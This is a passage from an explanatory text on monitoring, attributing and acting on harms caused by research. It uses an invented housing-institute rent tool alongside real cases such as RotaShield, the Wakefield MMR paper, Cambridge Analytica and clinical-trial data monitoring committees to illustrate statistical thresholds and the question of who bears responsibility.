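CDC says it detected the harm because the illness was distinctive, appeared soon after vaccination and occurred often enough for surveillance to pick it up. Harm from research is rarely so easy to detect. Landlords refuse tenants for many reasons, and a family may spend months in temporary housing before anyone asks why. Research organisations can more easily copy CDC's preparation than its favourable conditions. Before releasing the rent tool, the institute could record how often agents already refuse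 low-income applicants, since CDC could not have interpreted its 15 reports without the figures from New York. It could also arrange a second source of data that doesn't depend on people choosing to report.

### What silence shows

If the institute hears of no harm, it can sometimes calculate how much harm is still possible. Suppose the true chance of harm in each use is p. The chance of seeing no harm in n independent uses is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest rate that remains reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one at which this chance falls to 5%:

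(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. After 300 clean uses, the 95% upper bound on the rate of harm is about 3/300, or 1%. If people use the rent tool 50,000 times a year, a 1% rate would mean 500 harmed households a year. The institute could not honestly describe 300 clean uses as evidence that the tool was safe.

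The trials of the next rotavirus vaccines, RotaTeq and Rotarix, were very large but had the same limit. According to *Childhood Intussusception*, they ruled out a risk like RotaShield's, about 1 extra case in 10,000 infants, but later monitoring in some countries found 1 or 2 extra cases per 100,000. The rule of three doesn't apply directly, because some infants develop intussusception without any vaccine, but it gives a rough idea of the trial size needed. Even if vaccination were the only cause, a trial would need about 30,000 vaccinated infants without a case to rule out a risk of 1 in 10,000, and about 300,000 to rule out 1 in 100,000.

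The rule also assumes the uses are independent. If three charities each look up 100 households and each follows a single policy on scores, the institute has closer to three observations than 300. The approximation fails with so few observations, but the exact formula gives an upper bound of 63%, which is almost no reassurance.

Someone must also have checked each use well enough to notice any harm. If the institute's follow-up catches only half of all refusals and finds none in 300 uses, the true rate could still be as high as about 2%, rather than 1%. The institute could estimate its detection rate by asking charities for refusals they already know about and counting how many its follow-up had found.

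The bound covers only the kind of use the institute observed, so it does not apply to hidden uses. Landlords running downloaded copies may behave differently from charities that registered under their own names, so even a large number of clean records from the charities cannot set a limit on harm by the landlords. AI developers who publish a model's weights, the files needed to run it, face the same difficulty on a larger scale. In an international statement of research priorities for AI safety, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) note that people can alter such models and use them without oversight. They call for monitoring of the wider AI ecosystem and shared reporting of serious incidents, since a developer's own records cannot cover these uses.

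### The bias towards reporting success

Organisations also discourage reports of harm by asking mainly for good news. The United Kingdom uses the Research Excellence Framework to assess universities and allocate public money to them. Impact counts for a quarter of the assessment, and universities demonstrate it largely through case studies. Jancovich and colleagues point out that the template for these case studies has no space for failures. They also cite Derrick and colleagues, who coined the word "grimpact" in 2018 for the harmful effects of research and blamed these effects partly on evaluations that reward only positive results.

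FailSpace shows how easily a team could write a flattering impact report without stating anything false, by quoting a favourable survey and omitting a later one that few people answered. At the end of the first phase, the researchers surveyed 300 participants and received 100 replies. Of those who replied, 68% said the project had challenged their thinking and 73% felt it had built their confidence. The team later sent the survey to 500 people and got 7 replies. One recipient complained angrily that salaried researchers should not expect unpaid participants to keep filling in surveys, and several others asked to leave the mailing list.

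The project may also have done some harm. Many participants enjoyed the workshops, but some described talking about failure with words such as "shame" and "trauma". The researchers had arranged no support for people whose distress might continue, and neither they nor the ethics reviewers who approved the project had seen the need for it. They learned of the distress because they recorded participants' reactions during the project, whereas if they had only counted attendance they would have judged the workshops a success.

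Jancovich and Stevenson were judging their own project, and because it was about failure, they had a reason to find some. One case in the arts cannot show how often researchers conceal bad results elsewhere. Most of the failures they describe are also missed benefits rather than injuries, such as funders declining to adopt the method. But if an organisation hesitates to admit that its work achieved little, it will probably hesitate more to admit that the work hurt people.

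Changing the questions helps only partly. Some funders who worked with FailSpace rewrote their forms so that applicants described at the start what success and failure would look like, then assessed both at the end. Applicants responded well to the first part, but their final evaluations still tended to emphasise successes. Many people in the sector thought funders would punish them for admitting failure, although the funders denied it. One employee of an arts organisation mentioned possible failures in a draft funding application, and colleagues pressed them to remove the passage.

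The housing institute would meet the same reluctance if it asked the rent tool's developers to report on their own work, or councils to report on a scheme they had paid for. It could give the reporting to someone whose budget doesn't depend on the answer, and ask each council for its worst case as well as its best. It should also publish response rates alongside results. "68 of the 300 people we asked" would describe FailSpace's first survey more accurately than "68%".

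## Tracing a harm back to the research

The housing institute has a signal, since 12 of the 200 tracked uses of the rent tool ended in a refusal, but it doesn't know how many of those families would have lost the flat anyway. *Attribution* means comparing what happened with what would have happened if the institute had never released the tool, which nobody can observe.

### Creating a harm and bringing it forward

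An output creates a harm if the harm would never have occurred without it, and brings a harm forward if the same harm would have occurred later by another route. Suppose letting agents use the institute's tool and refuse 40 tenants a month whom they would have accepted if no such tool existed. Over two years they refuse 960. Suppose a software company was already building an equivalent tool and would have released it six months after the institute released its own. From the seventh month, agents would have refused 40 tenants a month even if the institute had released nothing. Only the refusals in the first six months, 6 × 40 = 240, are attributable to the institute's release.

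Those 240 refusals still harmed people, even though the practice would have reached the town six months later anyway. A family looking for a flat during those six months lost a home it would otherwise have had.

In general, the attributable harm is the harm that occurred minus the harm that would have occurred without the output, summed over every month. The result depends heavily on what the institute assumes about rivals. The table is based on the assumption that agents refuse 40 tenants a month in every case once the institute has released its tool.

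| What would have happened without the institute | Refusals a month without it | Attributable refusals in two years |
|---|---|---|
| A rival releases an equally popular tool after six months | 0, then 40 | 6 × 40 = 240 |
| A rival releases a less popular tool after six months | 0, then 25 | 240 + 18 × 15 = 510 |
| Nobody builds such a tool | 0 | 24 × 40 = 960 |
| A rival releases an equally popular tool on the same day | 40 | 0 |

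If the institute thought 240 and 960 equally likely, its best estimate would be their average, 600. It should be suspicious of the lower figure, because a rival gives it a convenient excuse. The company may have begun work only after seeing the institute's tool. In that case, nobody would have built one otherwise, and the figure is 960. A job advertisement or grant application from before the release would be better evidence of an independent rival than the company's word. The dispute over whether AI safety research sped up AI is also partly about the length of such an interval.

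### Five ways to evaluate an effect

*Evaluating impact from research* (Reed, Ferré and colleagues, 2021) offers a framework for connecting research with its effects. It defines impact as a benefit but recommends that evaluators assess negative effects as well. It distinguishes research that is *sufficient* for an effect, because it could have produced the effect alone, from research that is *necessary*, because the effect also needed other causes. Research is rarely a sufficient cause, since most effects come from a body of work that may include hundreds of studies.

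The rent tool isn't sufficient for a refusal, because an agent also has to decide to act on the score. If a rival was six months behind, the tool isn't strictly necessary for the later refusals either. Reed and colleagues use "necessary" more loosely, to mean any significant contributing factor. The institute could therefore show that its tool was necessary in their sense and still not know how many refusals to count.

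They sort evaluations into five designs. The applications to the rent tool are invented.

| Design | How it connects research with an effect | Use for the rent tool | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experimental and statistical methods | Compares cases with and without the research, or before and after it | Compare refusal rates at agencies that do and don't use the tool | Expensive, and a comparable group may not exist |
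| Systems analysis | Traces links through a network of people and causes | Map how the tool travelled from the institute to landlords' forums | Usually shows a contribution, not its exact size |
| Textual, oral and arts-based methods | Builds a case from several sources, including personal accounts | Interview agents, caseworkers and refused families | Small samples, and dependence on the witnesses' opinions |
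| Indicator-based approaches | Checks whether each expected step occurred | Follow the indicators in the institute's register | Can miss steps that nobody expected |
| Evidence synthesis | Combines the results of many evaluations | Pool studies of tenant screening from several cities | Needs earlier evaluations to combine |

### Comparison groups

The institute can use a comparison group to estimate what would have happened without the output. Suppose agencies that use the rent tool refused 30% of low-income applicants before its release and 42% afterwards, a rise of 12 percentage points. At similar agencies that don't use it, refusals rose from 28% to 32%, or 4 points. Whatever caused those 4 points, such as higher rents, presumably affected both groups, so the institute subtracts them and attributes the other 8 to the tool. Statisticians call this a *difference-in-differences* estimate.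 If the agencies using the tool see 500 low-income applicants a month, 8 points amounts to 40 extra refusals a month.

The comparison assumes that the two groups would have changed equally without the tool. Agencies that sought out a screening tool may have been getting stricter already, which the institute could check by comparing how refusals changed in each group over the year before release. The groups also affect each other, because families refused by agencies that use the tool will apply to agencies that don't, and those agencies may become choosier now that they have more applicants. That would raise refusals in the comparison group and make the tool look less harmful than it was. The institute could have made a more reliable comparison by opening the tool to towns in a random order, but it gave up that option when it published the code.

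Economists have used comparison groups to study one of the best-known cases of harmful research. In February 1998 *The Lancet* published a paper by Andrew Wakefield and colleagues on twelve children with developmental disorders and bowel symptoms. The parents of eight of the children blamed the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine. The paper did not claim to prove that the vaccine caused autism, but at a press conference Wakefield recommended separate vaccines until further research could rule out a link. Later studies found no link, and *The Lancet* retracted the paper in 2010.

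Anderberg, Chevalier and Wadsworth (2008), in *Anatomy of a Health Scare*, compared vaccination across 95 health authority areas in England. Between 1998 and 2003, MMR uptake fell by about ten percentage points more among parents who had stayed in education past 18 than among less educated parents. This suggests that parents were responding to information, since there is no obvious reason why a vaccine shortage, for example, would have affected educated parents most. But the comparison doesn't measure the whole effect of the scare, because less educated parents heard the news too and any fall that both groups shared cancels out. The educated parents also cut back on other childhood vaccines, so those vaccines can't serve as an unaffected comparison.

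The estimate also doesn't isolate the effect of the 1998 paper. Wakefield repeated the claim three more times up to 2002. BBC News published only 15 online articles on the controversy in 1998 and 1999, then 20 in one quarter after coverage took off in spring 2001. Anderberg and colleagues found that most of the relative decline came early, while coverage was still light. This points towards the original paper and its press conference, but it can't separate their effects. Both are outputs of a research organisation, and an incautious press conference can do harm even if the paper is careful.

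### Before-and-after series

If everyone has been exposed to an output, an evaluator can project the earlier trend forward and look for a jump at the time of release. Motta and Stecula (2021) did this for the United States in *Quantifying the effect of Wakefield et al. (1998) on skepticism about MMR*. They treated reports to VAERS, the database that gave the early warning about RotaShield, as a measure of worry about the MMR vaccine instead of as evidence of injury. Across 74,850 MMR reports from 1990 to 2019, they found that monthly reports rose immediately by about 70 after the Wakefield paper appeared (confidence interval 52 to 89).

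Other changes, such as easier online reporting, could also have raised the number of reports. Motta and Stecula repeated the analysis for the Hib vaccine, which young children also receive but Wakefield's paper had not identified as a risk. Reports about Hib rose slightly, but the rise was not statistically significant after accounting for the earlier trend. This makes a general change in reporting a less likely explanation.

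Their estimate of an extra 70 reports a month explains less than half of the rise in MMR reports. It comes to about 840 a year, while annual reports rose from under 2,000 before the paper to over 4,000 by 2004. The rest of the rise was gradual and could have come from later publicity or from something unrelated. Motta and Stecula also cite an earlier American study of vaccine refusals that found only a small, short-lived effect. The same paper can evidently cause a lot of worry and few refusals in one country, while in Britain, according to *MMR Vaccine Attitude and Uptake Research in the United Kingdom*, uptake fell to about 81% in 2003–4 and did not return to 90% until 2011. An evaluator therefore has to attribute a specific harm in a specific place.

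The housing institute could copy the Hib check. The institute's tool has no data on people who have just arrived from abroad, so agents cannot score them. If refusals of newcomers rose as sharply as refusals of everyone else when the tool appeared, something other than the tool probably caused the rise.

### Process tracing

*Process tracing* means looking within a single case for evidence that each step of a causal explanation occurred, and in the right order. The institute can use it to investigate what happened to one family, which statistics on hundreds of applicants can't explain. Reed and colleagues describe a version in which participants rank the possible causes, but the institute has firmer evidence than participants' opinions, because its website's logs record when an agent looked up a household.

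Suppose the research organisation examines the 12 refusals that produced the signal. In three, the agent looked up the family only after refusing it, so the score can't have been the reason. In four, the agent's email to the family gives the score as the only reason. In two, the applicant had failed a credit check that the agency applies to everyone, so the agency would have refused them anyway. The other three have no recorded reason. The tool therefore seems to have caused between four and seven of the 12 refusals. Even the emails may not give the real reason, since an agent who dislikes tenants on benefits may use the score as a respectable excuse.

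### Contribution analysis

*Contribution analysis* (Mayne, 2008) is a way of organising such evidence into a single argument when an experiment isn't practical. The evaluator sets out how the intervention was supposed to produce the result, tests each link in that account, tests rival explanations, and then looks for more evidence wherever the argument is weakest.

The institute's register already sets out the causal story, from agents finding the tool to refused families ending up in worse housing. Suppose the logs and emails confirm everything up to the refusals, but most of the families found a similar flat within a fortnight. The last step of the story would then be wrong, because the tool caused refusals and a miserable two weeks but not the homelessness the institute feared. If the families did end up in worse housing, the institute still has to test rival explanations. If rising rents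 were responsible, families who were never scored should have suffered as much. If insurers had begun to demand stricter checks, agents' written policies should have changed at about that time.

TASO's *Contribution analysis briefing* quotes Befani and Mayne, who say it is reasonable to conclude that the intervention made a difference if the links hold and the evaluator has accounted for the other major influences. This conclusion is weaker than an estimate of how large the difference was. The institute would still need comparison groups to arrive at 40 refusals a month, and evidence about the rival to arrive at six months. Evaluators also disagree about the method's limits. The World Bank Independent Evaluation Group's *Quality Guidance for Contribution Analysis in Practice* acknowledges uncertainty about which claims the method can support and how to judge its quality.

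### The grimpact study

*Towards characterising negative impact* (Derrick, Faria and colleagues, 2018) bases its account of "grimpact" on three cases: the MMR paper, the economic theory that supported financial deregulation before the 2008 crisis, and Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that acquired data on Facebook users from Aleksandr Kogan, an academic at Cambridge University.

They identified four features in these cases. First, the ordinary, responsible relations between researchers and the users of research had broken down. Second, blame was hard to assign. Third, researchers had gone beyond acceptable academic conduct, for instance by using data collected for research for commercial purposes. Fourth, the harm spread quickly to other fields and countries, and in the MMR case it continued after the retraction.

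Derrick and colleagues believed they could trace the MMR and Cambridge Analytica harms to individual publications. However, they conceded that the MMR paper's effect on vaccination was difficult to measure, and that indirect effects, such as resources diverted from autism research, were even harder to measure. In the Cambridge Analytica case, they could not identify what about the papers, apart from the researchers' behaviour, had led to harm. In the economics case, they could not say when a working assumption about efficient markets had become dogma. They cited a study of 19 economists, 15 of whom worked in some capacity with private financial institutions. Thirteen of those 15 had not disclosed these ties in any of the academic publications examined. The study is good evidence of undeclared interests, but it doesn't show that regulators would have acted differently without the economists'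 research.

Later evidence has undermined part of the Cambridge Analytica case. In their 2018 paper, Derrick and colleagues listed the 2016 Brexit referendum among the votes linked to the data. The ICO (2020), Britain's data protection regulator, reviewed 31 servers and more than 300,000 documents and concluded that the company had not been involved in the referendum campaign beyond some initial enquiries. Derrick and colleagues also listed a 2013 Kenyan election, although they wrote that Kogan built his app in 2014.

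The evidence for the American part of the story is stronger. The ICO confirmed that Cambridge Analytica combined Kogan's data with large quantities of commercial data, mainly about American voters. But the company built its models mostly with off-the-shelf tools, and some of its staff were concerned about their leaders' public claims of influence. Even if its advertising swayed some voters, Kogan's data may have added little to what anyone could buy. The ICO did not rule out an effect, because it was investigating how organisations handled data and did not measure votes. Byline Times (2020) complained that pro-Brexit figures were presenting a letter of limited scope as if it ruled out wrongdoing.

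The harm to privacy is much easier to attribute. Kogan's app collected data from an estimated 50 million Facebook profiles, including those of its users' friends, and the users had agreed only to academic research. That harm occurred whether or not any votes changed. An organisation that lists each harm separately can accept responsibility for one without waiting for proof of the others.

A larger weakness of the study is that Derrick and colleagues deliberately chose extreme cases. Extreme cases help to define a new idea, but they can't show which features distinguish harmful research from the rest. Useful findings also spread quickly to other fields, so without harmless studies for comparison, nobody can tell whether contagion is a sign of harm or only of fame. All three cases also involved some misconduct, so they provide little evidence about honest work that goes wrong.

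The group has since changed its position on misconduct. In a later post for the LSE Impact Blog, Derrick and Benneworth drew on four cases and concluded that grimpact did not arise solely from misconduct. In the slides for a 2026 talk, *Thinking about the prospect of AI's grimpact*, Derrick describes misconduct as "not always necessary". The new position is more plausible, but MMR is again the only case the blog post develops in detail. The rent tool involved no falsified data and no broken promises, so an inquiry that looked only for misconduct would clear the institute and overlook all 240 refusals.

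### Responsibility for what others do

Even a perfect estimate of the harm would not settle who is to blame for it. One view is that the users are, since the letting agent knew he was turning a family away, could have chosen otherwise, and was acting without any request from the institute. Fast Track Impact (2018), a research-impact training company, describes a web of users so complex that it is "almost impossible to assign any blame". Derrick and Benneworth point out that good results depend on the intentions of the people who take research up, and that researchers often lack the time, skills and freedom to place their findings only with well-meaning users. Holding researchers responsible for everything could also discourage useful work, because almost any study of poor tenants could help a landlord avoid them. Izzi and Murray (2019), in *Do no harm*, warn that powerful groups can co-opt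 research for their own ends, but also that too much risk aversion could weaken critical and open-ended work.

On the opposing view, misuse counts against researchers if they could have foreseen it. Jensen, Reed and colleagues (2025), in *Responsible research impact*, want researchers and institutions to predict negative effects, prevent them where possible and reduce them when they occur, with particular attention to vulnerable people. They also want to keep these duties light enough that researchers don't give up on public engagement. Zivony (2024), in *'Grimpact'*, argues that psychologists, who already assess the risks to their participants, should do more to prevent widespread harm. Derrick thinks researchers foresee some harms but leave them out because they spoil the story. One researcher told her, about a proposal, "we just did not want to distract reviewers away from the science".

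The two views conflict less than they appear to, because one person can be to blame without making another less so. The agent can be fully to blame for refusing a family while the institute is also to blame for giving him the means without taking precautions. How much the user is to blame depends partly on what he knew. Unlike the agent, British parents who delayed the MMR vaccine had an excuse, because they were relying on a doctor and a respected journal. They weren't misusing research, so most of the responsibility lies with the people who misled them.

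The institute's share of the responsibility depends on what it could have foreseen and how hard the harm would have been to prevent. Before release, it estimated a 34% chance of harm through letting agents, so it foresaw the risk, and requiring registration would have been an easy precaution. If the only way to prevent misuse had been to withhold the tool from every charity, the case against the institute would be much weaker. But it would be perverse to blame the institute more than a careless competitor just because it wrote the risk down. Both should be judged by what a reasonably careful researcher would have foreseen.

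Researchers often add that somebody else would have released the work anyway. That is a good reason to reduce an estimate from 960 refusals to 240, but it is a poor way to divide blame. Suppose the institute and the software company release equivalent tools on the same day. Each can truthfully claim that agents would have refused the same families without its tool. Under counterfactual attribution, neither is responsible for any harm, yet 40 families a month lose a flat because the tools exist. The method measures only the difference one organisation's decision made, so organisations doing the same thing also need to ask how much harm they cause together and whether they could all agree to restrict access.

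The institute doesn't have to settle who was to blame before it acts. The agent doesn't want to change the tool and the refused families can't, but the institute can remove household scores from its website even if the agent is entirely to blame.

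## Deciding how much evidence of harm is enough

If the housing institute removes household scores from its website, charities lose a tool that may be keeping families in their homes. If it waits until it is certain that the tool does more harm than good, landlords may turn away hundreds more tenants. It needs to set an *action threshold* beforehand, which is the level of evidence at which it will change what it does.

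### Deriving the threshold

Assume for simplicity that the rent tool is either harmless or harmful, and that the institute doesn't know which. If the tool is harmless, another year of use brings a gain of B. If it is harmful, another year brings a loss of H, after subtracting any good it does for charities. Stopping brings neither, so its value is zero. If p is the probability that the tool is harmful, the expected value of continuing is

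(1 − p)B − pH

The institute should stop once this falls below zero. That happens when B < p(B + H), or

p > B/(B + H)

In the invented case, B is 1 and H is 9, so the threshold is 10%. The institute can measure B and H in any unit, because only their ratio matters. For example, if a harmless tool would prevent 50 evictions a year, then at this ratio a harmful one would do net damage equal to 450 evictions.

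At release, staff put a 5% probability on the tool being harmful in this sense. The 34% in their register was the probability of any refusals leaving some families in worse housing, which is a much milder outcome.

How much new evidence should raise the estimate depends on how much more likely that evidence is if the tool is harmful than if it is harmless. Suppose 20 letting agents register in the first month. Staff think there was a 40% chance of this if the tool is harmful and a 20% chance if it is harmless, so the evidence is twice as likely under harm. The earlier estimate of 5% is the same as odds of 1 to 19. Doubling the odds gives 2 to 19, a probability of 2/21, or 9.5%, which is just low enough for the institute to continue.

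Suppose that instead of the registrations, the institute receives reports from three housing charities about refusals that mention a score. Staff put the chance of such reports at 60% if the tool is harmful and 15% if it is harmless, so they are four times as likely if it is harmful. The odds of harm rise to 4 to 19, a probability of 4/23, or 17.4%, so the institute stops.

If both things happened, multiplying two by four to arrive at 30% would be right only if the two pieces of evidence were independent. They probably aren't, because the agents who register are the ones likely to refuse people, so the reports would partly duplicate the evidence from the registrations.

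The decision is very sensitive to H:

| Loss if the tool is harmful (H), when B = 1 | Threshold | Decision at 9.5% | Decision at 17.4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | Continue | Continue |
| 4 | 20% | Continue | Continue |
| 9 | 10% | Continue | Stop |
| 10 | 9.1% | Stop | Stop |
| 19 | 5% | Stop | Stop |
| 99 | 1% | Stop | Stop |

Raising H from 9 to 10 reverses the first decision, but nobody could estimate the harm of a refusal that precisely. If staff thought H could be anywhere from 4 to 19, the threshold could be anywhere from 5% to 20%, a range that includes both probabilities. In that case, they would learn more from discussing how bad a refusal is than from counting another month's registrations. In the last row, the institute should not have released the tool, because its 5% estimate was already five times the threshold.

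The decision also depends on the starting estimate. If staff had begun at 2% instead of 5%, the charities' reports would have raised the probability to only 7.5%, and the institute would have continued.

Someone has to decide how bad a refusal is compared with an eviction. Tyson, Pedroza and colleagues (2016), in *Stopping guidelines for an effectiveness trial*, point out that any rule for stopping a medical trial contains a judgement of this kind, whether or not anyone states it. Investigators and doctors usually make the judgement, but Tyson and colleagues would prefer to base it on the views of patients who have experienced the benefits or the harms, or are most likely to. The institute's own researchers have probably been through neither an eviction nor a refusal, so it could ask families who have been through one or both.

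The formula also assumes that stopping causes no losses of its own and ends the harm. If charities had built their work around the tool, withdrawing it might cause an additional loss, C, and the threshold would rise to (B + C)/(B + H), or 15% if C is 0.5. If landlords kept using downloaded copies, so that stopping prevented only a third of the loss, the threshold would be B/(B + H/3), or 25%. The institute would then need more evidence to justify stopping because it had lost control of the tool. The formula also leaves out temporary pauses, which can be worthwhile for what the institute learns during them.

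### The problem of repeated checking

An organisation that monitors its work will check the evidence many times, and each check is another chance to mistake random variation for a real difference. Statisticians often summarise a comparison between two groups with a *z-statistic*, the difference between the groups divided by the typical size of chance variation in that difference. An ordinary test at the 5% level treats a z above 1.96 or below −1.96 as significant. If there is no real difference, a single test will still give a significant result 5% of the time.

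If the institute checks five times, at equal intervals, and stops at the first significant result, the chance of a false finding rises to about 14%. About half of these findings would be false alarms, and the rest would wrongly suggest that the tool prevented refusals. The chance would be 23% (1 − 0.95⁵) if each check used entirely new data, but it is lower because each check includes the data from earlier ones. Testing five unrelated indicators once each would give the full 23%, so a long register has the same problem as frequent checks.

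Clinical trials limit the chance of a false finding from repeated checks by requiring stronger evidence at the early ones. Dworkin, Evans and colleagues (2020), in *Essential statistical principles of clinical trials of pain treatments*, compare three sets of boundaries for a trial with five equally spaced checks, each of which keeps the overall chance of a false finding at about 5%.

| Boundary | z needed at the first four checks | z needed at the final check |
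|---|---|---|
| Haybittle–Peto | 3 each time | 1.99 |
| Pocock | 2.41 each time | 2.41 |
| O'Brien–Fleming | 4.56, 3.23, 2.63, 2.28 | 2.04 |

In the O'Brien–Fleming design, the value needed at each check is the final value divided by the square root of the fraction of the data collected so far. After a fifth of the data, that is 2.04/√0.2, or 4.56, which almost no trial will reach. A high early boundary makes sense because results from few patients vary widely, and Dworkin and colleagues give this as the main reason for the design's popularity. A trial that runs to its planned end also loses very little, because 2.04 is only slightly stricter than 1.96. The Pocock boundary makes it easier to stop early, but a trial that continues to the end needs stronger evidence there, and so more patients.

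A trial with fewer checks has different boundaries. *A randomized control trial to compare mortality* (Okello, Orem and colleagues, 2024) tested whether removing white cells from donated blood reduced deaths after transfusion in 277 patients at a cancer hospital in Uganda. The trial used a close variant of the O'Brien–Fleming design, which required a z of 2.96 after 50% of the data and 2.36 after 75%. To keep the overall chance of a false positive at 5%, the final value would have to be about 2.01. If there were no difference, a single test would give a result at least this extreme about 0.3% of the time at the first check's boundary, 1.8% at the second and 4.4% at the last.

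The trial also had a boundary for *futility*, the point at which further data are unlikely to show any benefit. It crossed that boundary at the second check but continued because the filtered blood was doing no extra harm, patients were enrolling quickly, and the filters would otherwise have expired unused. The trial found no clear difference in deaths (4.6% against 6.2% within 30 days), and it was probably too small to settle the question. People can override a boundary for good reasons, but those reasons are more convincing if they wrote them down beforehand.

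Suppose the institute had planned to track 400 uses of the rent tool and 2,000 uses of its other tools. The signal it found after 200 and 1,000 uses would then have come at the halfway point. In a comparison of two groups, z is the square root of chi-squared, so the chi-squared of 10.3 gives a z of about 3.2. With the correction for small counts, z is 2.97, just above the boundary of 2.96. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, even after allowing for repeated checks. The boundary does not rule out the other explanation, that landlords use this tool more than they use the others.

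The B/(B + H) rule allows many more false alarms than a trial would. Starting from a 5% probability of harm, the institute would reach the 10% threshold with evidence only about 2.1 times as likely if the tool is harmful as if it is harmless. If the institute monitored a harmless tool indefinitely, the chance of ever seeing such evidence could be as high as 1/2.1, or 47%, by Ville's inequality. Requiring evidence 20 times as likely under harm would lower that limit to 5%. The institute can reasonably accept the higher figure because it judged missing a real harm to be nine times as bad as withdrawing a harmless tool. But it should expect to withdraw some harmless tools, and shouldn't treat each such withdrawal as a failure of the system.

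### Data monitoring committees

Even a good threshold can fail if the people who apply it want the work to continue. In 1967 an outside group advising the US National Institutes of Health proposed that a formal committee review the accumulating data in large trials. Such committees were meant to watch for harm to patients during a trial, because people closely involved in designing and conducting it could not be fully objective. Their modern form is the *data monitoring committee*, which the US drug regulator describes in detail in its draft guidance, *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (FDA, 2024).

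The trial's sponsor, usually a company or public body, generally appoints the members, sometimes together with the committee that runs the trial. Most are doctors who specialise in the disease or people experienced in running trials, and at least one should be a statistician. For trials with unusually high risks, FDA suggests considering a medical ethicist. Members may accept payment for committee work but should have no other ongoing financial tie to the sponsor or its direct competitors. FDA also advises against appointing people with strong known views about the treatment. For the rent tool, this would rule out both the lead developer and a campaigner who had already called for its withdrawal.

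The committee sees the results for each treatment group while the trial is running, but the investigators, sponsor and patients generally don't. If investigators knew that the new drug was doing badly, they might recruit different patients or interpret symptoms differently, which would make the final comparison unfair. A separate statistician prepares the figures and presents them in a closed session. The sponsor can attend an open session, which covers matters such as recruitment and missing data. Results divided by group aren't safe to share even if the groups are labelled only "A" and "B", because FDA treats them as unblinded.

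After each review, the committee usually advises the sponsor to continue the trial as designed, and its report may be a single sentence. It can also recommend lowering the dose, excluding patients at particular risk, giving participants a new warning, or suspending or ending the trial. It should not redesign the trial after seeing the results.

The sponsor makes the final decision. This looks like a serious weakness, since the organisation with the most to lose can overrule the committee it appointed to restrain it. The Clinical Trials Transformation Initiative (CTTI, 2025) recommends a partial remedy. If the sponsor and the committee can't agree, the sponsor should send its decision, its reasons and the committee's written recommendation to regulators and ethics boards, which may then act on their own. CTTI also recommends that the committee be able to call extra meetings and request new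 analyses without telling the sponsor, and that its members avoid meeting at the sponsor's premises or anywhere particularly luxurious.

The people who know most about a subject have often worked with the organisations active in it. FDA warns that too rigid a definition of independence would exclude the most knowledgeable researchers. CTTI would accept minor past connections, such as service several years earlier on a committee for a different product, if members disclose them.

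A small institute could copy much of this cheaply. In the invented case, it might recruit a panel of a university statistician, a debt adviser and a former tenant whom an agent had once refused. The panel would agree on the threshold before release and see the refusal figures before the developers did. The director would still decide, but would have to publish the panel's advice whenever she rejected it. Publication would have to replace the check of giving her reasons to a regulator, since none would receive them.

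Trials also separate monitoring the results from deciding whether an event counts, for instance whether a patient's chest pain was a heart attack. The FDA says the monitoring committee shouldn't make that decision because it has seen the results by group. The people who make it shouldn't know which treatment the patient received. Similarly, whoever at the institute decides whether a score caused a particular refusal shouldn't know how close the total is to the threshold. Otherwise, a developer attached to the tool might find a reason to classify the next refusal as unrelated.

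### Why harm needs less proof than benefit

The boundaries in the table are symmetrical, so they require as much evidence to stop for harm as to stop for benefit. FDA's draft says that it is usually appropriate to demand less proof of harm, but offers little argument for this. Tyson and colleagues think less proof should probably be required because of the duty to do no harm, the need to protect patients in the trial, and the value of saving limited research money for more promising treatments. The threshold formula also supports requiring less evidence to stop if wrongly continuing is worse than wrongly stopping. How much less is unsettled, as Tyson and colleagues acknowledge.

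FDA also describes an exception for treatments that appear to be working. The committee may then need a more precise estimate of a possible side effect, because patients could lose a real benefit, so FDA wants committees to see evidence of benefit as well as harm. King & Spalding's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Use of Data Monitoring Committees in* (2024), a law firm's summary, identifies this as a major change of emphasis from FDA's 2006 guidance. Similarly, a panel for the rent tool that saw only refusals could not estimate B, and every refusal would look like a reason to stop.

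According to the draft, a committee may need more evidence to recommend stopping a trial than a safety team needs to report a possible serious risk to FDA. The institute could likewise set a lower threshold for warning people, perhaps 7%, and keep 10% for stopping. At 9.5%, after the 20 agents registered, it would leave the tool online but tell councils and charities what it had seen and ask them to look out for refusals.

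FDA describes these recommendations, published in February 2024, as neither final nor in effect. Its 2026 list for drugs, *Newly Added Guidance Documents*, contains no final version, so the 2006 guidance still stands. Even a final version would not bind sponsors, who have to appoint a committee only for certain emergency research in which patients cannot give consent.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial is a famous example of stopping for harm. Survivors of a heart attack who have frequent irregular heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly, so many doctors prescribed drugs to suppress those beats, which seemed obviously likely to save lives. The trial first tested whether a drug suppressed a patient's irregular beats and, if it did, randomly assigned the patient to stay on the drug or take a placebo. More patients died on two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, than on the placebo,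 and the investigators stopped both drugs early on the recommendation of the trial's monitoring board.

No doctor could have discovered this from individual patients, because a death after a heart attack is unsurprising. The FDA says the same of heart attacks in trials of older people, since many would have happened anyway and only a comparison of rates can show an excess. Some reactions are so distinctive that a single case can implicate a drug, such as agranulocytosis, a dangerous loss of white blood cells. An ordinary rise in refusals is closer to the heart attacks, while an email from a letting agent that gives the score as the reason for a refusal is closer to a distinctive reaction.

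The trial also shows that monitoring the wrong indicator can hide harm. The drugs affected the heartbeat as doctors expected, so anyone who had monitored only the heartbeat would have judged them a success. Similarly, the rent tool could predict arrears accurately, and charities could use it every day, while the families it was meant to help were losing their homes.

### Whether early stopping exaggerates harm

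A trial that stops at an early check tends to overstate the effect it found, because it stops only if the result is extreme, and extreme results are partly due to chance. Suppose the rent tool really raises refusals by 4 percentage points, and the typical chance variation at the halfway check is 2 points. To reach the boundary of z = 2.96, the institute must observe a rise of at least 2.96 × 2, or about 5.9 points. About one such study in six would stop at that check, and the average rise observed in those studies would be about 7 points, compared with the true rise of 4.

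Tyson and colleagues expect the same for harms as for benefits, and warn that frequent checks make misleading results especially likely. If a committee wrongly concludes that a good treatment is harmful, many future patients may go without it. Similarly, if the rent tool were wrongly judged harmful, families could lose their homes because a charity no longer knew whom to call.

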